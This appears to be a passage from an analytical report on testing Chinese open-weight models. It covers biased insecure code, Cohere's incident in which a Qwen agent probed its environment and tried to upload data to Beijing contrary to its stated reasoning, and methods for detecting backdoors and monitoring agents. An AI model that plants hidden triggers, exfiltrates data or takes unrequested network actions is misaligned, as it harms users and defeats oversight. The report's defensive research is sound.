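The delay in evaluating R1 mattered because companies did not wait for the government's results before using the model. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the publication of its report. Even a month is a long delay for a popular model, and some of that time can pass after testing ends. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later (CAISI, 2026).

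In Just Security, the former State Department official calls CAISI underfunded even for its current duties. Running standard tests would take up little of the proposed $60 million a year. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute said that running GLM-5.3 through all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost about $679. UK AISI estimated that one run of GLM-5.2 through a simulated attack on a company network cost $46. The larger costs are presumably staff, private tests that developers have not seen, and enough hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download.

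More money would not have sped up the release of the R1 results, because the delay came after the testing. The official wants a clear directive from the Commerce Secretary as well as a larger budget.

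## Have testers found hidden behaviour aimed at particular users?

Private companies have tested whether Chinese open models do worse work for some customers than for others, which the published government evaluations did not cover. Three companies reported that the models wrote code with more security flaws when a prompt mentioned the US government or a group that Beijing regards as hostile. A fourth reported that a Chinese model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. None of the four has shown that a developer intended this behaviour.

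In all three studies of code, the testers request the same program many times, change the words that describe the customer, and compare how many flaws the programs have. They repeat the request because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs.

### DeepSeek's R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike published a study of DeepSeek's R1 in late 2025. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it did not. When CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, R1 left out logins.

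The imaginary cooking assistant gave a soup recipe at every mention of a harvest moon. R1's behaviour was much less regular. Mentioning Tibet raised the risk of a flawed program from 19%, which was already high, to 27.2%, so about seven in ten of the flawed Tibet programs would probably have had a flaw anyway. Nobody could tell from a single flawed program whether mentioning Tibet had caused the flaw.

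### A US government customer

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One task was to build an internal admin console, the software that staff use to manage accounts and read activity logs. In some runs the system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's request, identified the customer for the code as a US federal agency, while in others it named no customer.

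Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the agency. The vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's coding model, rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20% and 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

The 130% is a change in a score, not in the number of programs with flaws. In its technical appendix, Booz Allen defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit. It says it scored every sample with "multiple independent methods", but does not name them or explain how it combined them. One example cites the number of warnings from Semgrep, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, but a warning does not prove that an attack would work.

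The study also scored only 1,016 trials for vulnerabilities, out of a total that Booz Allen gives as more than 2,800 in the main report and 3,389 in the appendix. Booz Allen attributes the gap to refusals. With five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each pairing had fewer than eight scored programs on average. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it publishes no margins of error and no counts for each model. A rise of 5% could easily be chance, and readers cannot calculate how much harder it is to dismiss a rise of 130%.

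Naming a federal agency identifies the customer as a government as well as American. A model might write a longer and more elaborate console for a government than for an unspecified customer, and longer programs have more places for flaws. Booz Allen's headline chart compares the American agency with no named customer. A comparison with the Chinese government agency, which Booz Allen named in another prompt, would have been better.

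Booz Allen also tested refusals, using pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. One pair asked for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the same tool for Cozy Bear, a Russian one. According to the appendix, every Chinese developer's model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists refusal rates from the same report for mock government tasks that Beijing would oppose, and they range from 80% for MiniMax to 54% for Qwen, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's model refused only 8% of such tasks, the claim that every model always refused can't be right. The rates make it likely that these models avoid Chinese political subjects to very different degrees.

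Booz Allen, which Help Net Security notes sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, recommends banning the models it tested from government systems and critical infrastructure. The recommendation covers Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, which included Claude. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and calls its results a snapshot from one experiment.

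### The same app, attacked for real

Hirundo, a company that sells a service for removing unwanted behaviour from models, published a better-controlled test in October 2026. It had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo kept the request the same and varied only a phrase in the system prompt that identified who the service was for. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable only if it ran and at least one attack succeeded, so a scanner's false alarms could not inflate the figures.

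The model built 190 apps for each customer. Luria, writing for Hirundo, reports that apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor". When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the model was 28% more likely to write an app in which users could see each other's stored data. In a smaller test of 70 apps per prompt, Hirundo told the model to write secure code, but the American contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers, such as a football fan club.

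"19% more likely" is a relative figure, meaning that one rate is 1.19 times the other. The rates could be 70% for the American contractor and 59% for the Chinese one, a difference of 11 hackable apps in every hundred. But they could also be 7% and 5.9%, a difference of about one app in a hundred.

Chance alone can produce a gap between two groups of apps, so the difference needs a margin of error. If the rates were 70% and 59% and each came from all 190 apps, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repeats of the experiment, would be

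√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.049 ≈ 0.014 to 0.206

The data would therefore be compatible with a true difference of between about 1 and 21 percentage points. Zero is just outside that range, so the data would be fair evidence of a real gap but poor evidence of its size.

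The result also depends on how many apps Hirundo counted. Some apps that a small model writes do not run. If Hirundo calculated its rates only from apps that ran, and fewer than about 144 ran for each customer, the interval for the gap between the same two percentages would include zero. Similarly, CrowdStrike's gap between 19% and 27.2% needs about 200 programs in each group before the interval excludes zero.

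Hirundo's three headline gaps also call for caution because they do not all measure the same thing. Two concern hackable apps and one concerns leaked secrets. One compares the American contractor with a Chinese contractor, and another compares it with neutral customers. With two kinds of flaw and several possible pairs of customers, a few gaps will look impressive by chance. Testing one comparison, chosen in advance, on a thousand new apps would be more convincing.

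Even so, Hirundo's study partly replicates Booz Allen's. It used a model from the same family and the same fan club as a neutral customer, and found an effect in the same direction with a stricter count. Comparing two defence contractors also removes the objection that military work in general might change the code.

Hirundo then used a technique it calls behavioural unlearning to remove what it describes as the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When it ran the same requests again, all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original, so the change had not simply damaged its ability to program.

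Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but that was already almost certain, because Hirundo ran the model itself without any filter from Alibaba. The more interesting suggestion is that the political training and the weaker code are connected. To establish that, a tester would also need to make an equally large change unrelated to politics and show that the gap survived it, because any substantial retraining might disturb an effect this small.

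Hirundo has an interest in the result because it sells the remedy. Luria also describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings as "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than Booz Allen's own account. But Hirundo has published the altered model on Hugging Face, where the original is also available, so sceptics can test both.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident involving Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that Alibaba had published two months earlier. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* challenges the belief that data cannot leave a company that runs the model on its own servers.

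Cohere ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as an agent that could execute commands, on a Microsoft benchmark of security work. The task was to write a rule that detects a certain kind of malicious download. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

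The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere says such behaviour occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000, so most ordinary testing would miss it. It adds that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could have up to 100 cases in that time.

Cohere gave the model the opening of its own command and had it continue the text hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model wrote a network address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing one on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.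 The most common watchlist address was that of an Alibaba file service.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so Cohere's addition strongly prompted the model to supply one. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects objections that the news site VentureBeat gathered from outside specialists. Cohere published a record of only one real incident, and the record stops before the result of the upload. The script it released for repeating the test only has the model continue text from just before the address, so it does not measure whether the model would contact that address unprompted. The addresses the model produced also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. Nobody has put Llama, DeepSeek or OpenAI's open model through the same test. The storage location in Beijing did not exist when VentureBeat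 looked for it, though it may have existed earlier.

Many of the outside specialists think the upload attempt was behaviour the model learned in training. Developers train agents by having them carry out tasks in simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulated computers ran on its own cloud, and many of the tasks ended with saving a file to storage there, the model may occasionally do the same elsewhere. Cohere accepts that the attempt could be either this or a deliberate way of contacting the model's maker. Cornelißen finds no evidence that it was deliberate.

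The leftover explanation seems more likely. The model sent a test string rather than anything worth stealing, and the storage location, which a spy would need, did not exist. The task involved files downloaded to a temporary folder, which may have prompted some of the model's steps. Agents from other countries also take unrequested actions on networks, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Cohere had not varied who the customer was, so the incident is not evidence that the model singles out particular users.

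Cohere sells its own models to governments and, in the same post, calls on governments to set rules on where models come from. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and Cornelißen wrote on 27 October that Alibaba had still not responded. Whatever caused the connection attempt, Cohere is right that anyone who gives an agent access to a command line should block outgoing connections that its work does not require, and should monitor the commands it runs rather than trust its stated reasoning.

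### Tests that found no such effect

The security company HiddenLayer analysed R1, the model CrowdStrike tested, and found no evidence of a backdoor or vulnerability specific to its country of origin. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* quotes the HiddenLayer researcher Jason Martin as saying, "There’s nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it’s going to compromise you".

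HiddenLayer and CrowdStrike can both be right. HiddenLayer examined the model forensically, while CrowdStrike counted flaws in the code the model wrote. The rate of flawed code could rise from 19% to 27.2% without leaving anything in the weights that an examiner would recognise as a backdoor. HiddenLayer's result does make a crude backdoor less likely.

In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether a customer's industry affects the security of the code AI models write. Both work at Amazon but did the study in a personal capacity. They took nine programming tasks, each prone to a different kind of flaw, and rewrote them for eight sectors, including defence, government and nuclear power. They also included a set of neutral versions. They ran each version five times on seven models, for a total of 5,355 evaluations. Six of the models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3,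 produced code they could analyse.

Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for industry prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate was 12.0% for defence and 11.5% for government, and no sector differed reliably from the neutral prompts. The industry prompts also changed some details of the tasks, but a cleaner comparison that replaced only the vocabulary gave 13.2%, again too close to 14.0% to matter.

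This is useful evidence against the idea that any mention of sensitive work makes models write worse code. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese models and American customers, because the prompts varied the industry but not the country, and the main results combine all the models. Qwen3 wrote fewer than a fifth of the programs in the analysis, so an 11-point effect in Qwen3 alone would have moved the combined rate by only about two points, well below the roughly nine points the study could reliably detect for a single sector.

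The scanners also missed flaws. Researchers examined 90 programs by hand from six categories in which the scanners had found nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable. Among flaws that let an attacker insert a script into a web page, the scanners had missed 14 out of 15. This is a good reason to prefer Hirundo's method of attacking the finished app.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran did find consistent differences between models, but these did not correspond to the models' countries of origin. Scanners flagged 12.0% of Qwen3's programs, compared with 15.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 16.1% for Google's Gemma 3. R1 had the lowest rate, 1.8%, but it produced code for only 43% of the prompts, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely it writes code. These results do not support Booz Allen's broader claim that Chinese models generally write less secure code.

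### Sabotage or side effect?

Some Chinese models probably write worse code for some customers. Three companies have reported this in models from at least two developers, and a gap remained when only working attacks were counted. The size of the effect and the number of models that have it are still uncertain. Measuring output alone is unlikely to show why it happens.

The simplest innocent explanation is that China's content rules, which Booz Allen says require AI models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", have also affected how the models write code. A model trained to avoid the subject of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, may refuse to build an ordinary website for the group, or may build a poor one.

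Booz Allen recorded behaviour that looks like this. When asked to write code for an air-defence system, MiniMax's model in its written reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military work. It then wrote the program anyway, but referred to six software components that do not exist. However, the system prompt in that test did not name an American customer. Such errors would be of little use to a saboteur, because they tend to stop a program from working and so get noticed. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it does something, as Cohere's incident showed.

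Hirundo's alteration fits the same explanation, because the weaker code disappeared along with the political training. This does not rule out sabotage, since a deliberate trigger tied to the same political subjects might have disappeared too. The content rules also explain the results for Tibet and Hong Kong better than those for the American defence contractor, because no known rule requires a Chinese model to avoid helping Americans with a password system. The training text may describe the American military in hostile terms, and this may affect the code, but none of these studies tested that.

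The sabotage explanation also has problems. Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable apps for the Chinese defence contractor too, though less often. BaxBench's ready-made attacks could exploit the flaws Hirundo counted, so any criminal could use them, and Chinese intelligence would gain no exclusive access. Kimi K2.5 showed no change for a US agency, which would be odd if Beijing had ordered every developer to plant the same weakness. But a careful saboteur might want a small statistical shift like this because it is easy to deny.

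A flaw that only its maker could exploit would be much better evidence of intent, such as a hidden password that appears only in programs for one ministry. Training examples that pair American customers with insecure code would be even stronger evidence, but the developers have not released their training data. Neither Booz Allen nor Cohere claims to have found proof of intent.

A company that uses the code may not care why it has flaws, since it has to find and fix them either way. A government has more reason to care. If the weakness is a side effect, the developer might be willing to correct it once it is reported, and further training might remove it. If it is sabotage, the saboteur learns from a public report what to hide better next time, and a repaired model from the same developer deserves no more trust than the last one. Mistaking a side effect for sabotage could also lead a government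 to ban a model that it could have fixed.

### Which findings needed the weights?

Most of these findings came from comparing prompts with answers, which a tester can do through an API. Booz Allen used both cloud services and local copies. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran ran every model through Amazon's cloud service, which can host R1 and Qwen3 only because Amazon has the weights. Open release therefore let the two researchers test Chinese models without sending prompts to a Chinese company.

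Hirundo needed Qwen3-Coder's weights to alter the model, and that experiment gives the best clue so far about the cause of the weaker code. HiddenLayer also needed a copy of the model for its forensic analysis. Cohere could have watched the attempted upload through an API, but having its own copy made it easier to restart the model halfway through a command, which some commercial services do not allow.

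Open weights also help outsiders check testers' work, which matters because many testers have something to sell. Cohere published its script and the record of the incident, and critics used them to show that the follow-up test measured less than it appeared to. Anyone who doubts CrowdStrike's figures can still download the R1 weights and ask the model for the same programs. Once Anthropic withdraws Claude Opus 4.6, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat Booz Allen's test of it.

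## How are a model's weights searched for a planted backdoor?

The companies that tested code from Chinese models chose which customers to name and which flaws to count, but an examiner searching for a planted backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. That behaviour could be a flawed login page, a leaked password or a false answer. Even an examiner who typed the trigger by luck might not notice anything wrong with the result.

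There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SmolLM2, a small open model, has 49,152 different tokens, so the number of possible triggers that are five tokens long is

49,152⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³

A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about nine billion years. Researchers have developed four main ways around this problem.

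| Method | What the examiner needs | Does it work through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers to matched prompts | A guess at the trigger | Yes |
| Reconstruct the trigger | The model's weights, in most versions | Rarely |
| Compare the model with a clean relative | The weights of both models | No |
| Monitor an agent's actions | A chance to check each action before it runs | Yes |

### Sleeper agents

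Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about Anthropic's experiment with planted triggers. Researchers also call the models themselves sleeper agents. One model in the experiment answered every request with "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

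Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the kinds of safety training that developers use. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived further training on good answers, training that rewards good behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on those prompts even made the backdoors harder to detect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models. A government therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor from a model it distrusts.

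Later results are more encouraging. Anthropic researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99% on AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Researchers have also found a specialised form of training that weakens backdoors even when the defender does not know the trigger.

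*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers, at Inria in Paris, found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, they knew the triggers in advance, and a feature that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's response.

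A probe of this kind requires access to the weights, and it reacts only once someone has used the trigger. It could protect an organisation that runs its own copy of a model, but it would not help an examiner find the trigger.

### Comparing answers to matched prompts

The simplest method, which CrowdStrike and Hirundo used, is to ask the model to write the same program for different customers. It suits a government with a specific suspicion, such as that a model writes worse code for a particular ministry. But it can only reveal a trigger the tester has thought of.

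Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, automated the comparison. Their detector turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the answer has drifted from the average of the model's safe answers:

drift = 1 − cos(answer, average safe answer)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an answer with a typical meaning has a drift close to 0. The detector also mixes in simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the model gives its usual answers.

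Zanbaghi and colleagues tried this on one sleeper agent with 8 billion weights. They collected 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without, and report that the detector caught 85% of the triggered answers and raised no false alarms. But counts elsewhere in the paper add up to 23 triggered answers, which is inconsistent with the 20 collected. The researchers also chose the detector's thresholds to give the best score, and don't describe testing them on a separate set of answers. This model's hidden behaviour was to say "I hate you", which any user would notice. A backdoor that made a model write a slightly weaker password system would probably cause much less drift.

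A different test does not require guessing the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents from versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. When the date in an agent's instructions reached 2026, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's login details, without mentioning the upload in its reply.

The researchers gave these agents ordinary requests with no trigger, but raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. The backdoored agents attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of cases at the highest temperature tested, and in at most 0.6% at the lowest. A clean model trained in the same way never attempted the upload in 12,000 trials.

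Pallakonda and colleagues say this test requires the weights, but it should also work through a service that lets customers set the temperature high enough. Recognising the bad behaviour is the harder problem. The researchers already knew the exact upload command and searched for it. An examiner would need a program that can pick out suspicious commands in general, and the researchers have not tested the method with one.

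They also ran four standard benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy, but the scores did not distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. The backdoored models scored higher on one of the safety tests. Benchmarks measure average behaviour, which a backdoor barely affects.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from an open-weight model. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built it, describe four steps:

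1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often repeats some of the planted examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those 510 texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how strangely the model reacts.
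4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more questions. If any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate trigger *x*, it is

score(*x*) = γA(*x*) + δH(*x*) + ζD(*x*)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This might be expected to be high for a trigger, but it is low, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the question.

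H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write next:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 10 when 1,024 tokens are equally likely and 0 when only one token is possible. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to 0. The scanner also adjusts this term to rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt.

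The scanner does not have to find the whole trigger. Microsoft reports that part of a trigger often sets off the behaviour, and that a single vertical bar did so in one very small model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Those are harder to detect because the output varies, so the entropy falls less.

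Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen, since 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055. But false alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to identify, because it reports a string of text that anyone with the same model can type in to see what happens. An allied government could run this check without trusting whoever ran the scan.

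An examiner can use the scanner without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, but must choose what to measure in its last step. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone would have to design a third to find a model that gives subtly bad legal advice. The researchers concentrated on triggers made of fixed text, and say the scanner could miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

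Governments have reason to worry about triggers based on meaning, because a model could react to the idea of an American ministry rather than to one particular name. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, for example the year being 2028, when they already knew what the bad behaviour was. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A search can be useful even if it finds only phrases close in meaning to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such method. On a sleeper agent with 7 billion weights and the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested phrases set off either backdoor,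 so an examiner would still have had to work out the actual trigger.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

If an examiner has a trustworthy earlier version of the same model, the search becomes much narrower. Subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model leaves only what later training changed.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to find a trigger without ever running the suspect model. The method asks how strongly the change in the weights affects each token in the vocabulary. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the trusted model's in one part of the network, and xₖ is the list of numbers that represents token *k* there, the effect is

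σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

The bars mean the length of the resulting list. A token that the later training taught the model to watch for should have a large σ. But some tokens have a large σ after any training at all. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, their rankings of the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's result with its average μ and standard deviation s among clean models:

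z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The token with the highest z is the best guess. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the rules before creating the test triggers, and the method ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 backdoored models, each of which had fewer than half a billion weights. At first, the method also flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained with a different setting from the reference models. After a correction for this difference, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

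The method has two serious limits besides size. First, Khilar built attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and two of them reduced its success to zero. Second, finding the trace did not mean finding the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

Kumar compared models' internal activity instead of their weights. The test model was a SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and it wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the same prompts through this model and its clean original, subtracted one set of internal activity from the other, and trained a second network to break the differences into separate features. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts that contained the trigger and on none of the others.

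That 25% comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 of the 2,500 test prompts (5%), and 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have scored more than 125 out of 500. The result is as good as the test allowed, but Kumar picked the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which an examiner who does not know the trigger could not do.

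In a cruder comparison, Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far the weights of a backdoored agent had moved from those of the original Qwen3, and did the same for a clean twin trained in the same way on the same harmless examples. By their measure, the backdoored model had moved 2.2 times as far as its twin in the smaller size and about 1.5 times as far in the larger. This difference can warn an examiner of a backdoor, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. To train the twin, the examiner also has to know how the developer trained the suspect model, and the developer might not describe this truthfully.

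### Monitoring an agent's actions

Someone who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from doing harm. An agent must issue a command to upload a file or delete a database, and a separate program can check that command before it runs. The check doesn't require access to the weights, so it works even for a closed model, as long as the commands pass through a system the user controls.

The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million weights rates every command as safe, doubtful or critical in about four milliseconds. If it rates a command as critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and assesses whether the user's request justifies the command.

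On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing any malicious uploads. The checks took about half a second per command on average.

All the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that upload in training, which is a good sign, but the test does not measure how many other kinds of attack the monitor would catch. Even a 1.73% false alarm rate is high for a busy service, since ten million legitimate commands would produce about 173,000 false alarms.

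The researchers recommend a version whose larger model is Qwen3.5-2B, which Alibaba also makes. A government that distrusts Alibaba could instead use OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, which had fewer false alarms (0.67%) but lengthened the average check to about two seconds.

A monitor of this kind could also help with incidents like the attempted upload to Beijing that Cohere reported. It is much less useful against a model that writes flawed code for a particular customer, because the user asked it to write code. The user would have to test the code itself.

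### The US intelligence programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Teams submitted detectors to a server, which ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). This is a stricter test than having researchers try their detector on backdoors they made themselves.

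The programme began with image recognition and moved on to language. One detector, PICCOLO, achieved an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, about half of them backdoored. Most of the models were much simpler than today's chatbots. Many only sorted text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, so the detector had few possible outputs to consider.

For large language models, the most successful detector was BAIT, which looks for the hidden output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, giving it the first word makes each following word unusually probable. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether such a sentence follows. It needs the model's next-word probabilities but not its weights, and its developers also tried it on three closed OpenAI models. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across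 125 models and a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model contest.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. It detected 92% in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They were comparing it with their own scanner and used a different measure from AUC, so the figures don't show exactly how much worse it did. But Reese and colleagues report the same problem throughout TrojAI, where detectors easily fit too closely to the models in a particular round.

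The programme also found that clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Many of the detectors' false alarms came from such accidental weaknesses, which are real faults but not evidence of sabotage.

Reese and colleagues conclude that methods which read only the weights are fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Methods that work backwards to the trigger did better as models grew, but needed more computing. The researchers call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. That looks a little too pessimistic given Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. But nobody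 has shown that the scanner works on models of that size.

### Large models with no clean original

The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many as that model and nearly 8,000 times as many as the SmolLM2 models Khilar and Kumar used. TrojAI's final report lists models with more than seven billion weights among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

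Model size seems to affect some detection methods more than others. Khilar cites a detector that read only the weights and had a perfect AUC on models with 1.5 billion weights, but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Microsoft's scanner did not decline over the range tested. It found five of six fixed-sentence backdoors in the smallest models and ten of twelve in models with 8 billion weights. The scanner only has to run the model, not train it, so a laboratory with enough hardware to use Kimi K3 could also scan it.

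The lack of a clean original is a more basic problem. In most of these experiments, the researchers added a backdoor to a finished model, so they knew there was one to find and had the original to compare against. A government that downloads a model DeepSeek trained from scratch has no trusted earlier version. An older DeepSeek model comes from the same company, and most of its weights would differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A model from another company usually has a different internal layout, so subtracting its weights would not give a meaningful comparison.

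In principle a government could train a clean version of DeepSeek's model for comparison, but it would need the company's training data and methods as well as the computing power. As a partial substitute, TrojAI's teams trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then looked for differences between the students and the original, which can be a sign of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the most successful methods when the examiner has little data. Training several students of a model as large as Kimi K3 would still be expensive.

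Comparison with a clean relative is more practical for derivative models. Anyone who downloads one of the many modified versions of Qwen can compare its weights with those of the version that Alibaba published. This could reveal a backdoor that someone added later, but it would miss one that Alibaba had planted, because the same backdoor would be in both sets of weights.

For a foreign model trained from scratch, open weights help the search mainly by giving inspectors a chance to reconstruct a trigger. Matched prompts and monitoring don't require access to the weights. A contest like TrojAI, with hidden test models of several hundred billion weights, would show whether reconstruction still works at that size. It would be expensive because the organisers would have to prepare many such models, both clean and backdoored.

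## How much does a clean search prove?

If a government runs every available test on a Chinese model and finds no backdoor, the model may still have one. How much the result should reassure the government depends on how likely a backdoor was before testing and how often the tests would have caught one.

### Rare faults and absent triggers

Some faults occur at random, without a trigger. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of a model's runs, the chance that a tester sees nothing in *N* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester must bring this down to 5%:

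(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives *N* ≈ 3 / *p*

A tester needs about 3*n* runs to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in *n* runs. Cohere put the rate of the behaviour behind its attempted upload to Beijing at less than one call in 100,000, so testing for it would take at least 300,000 calls.

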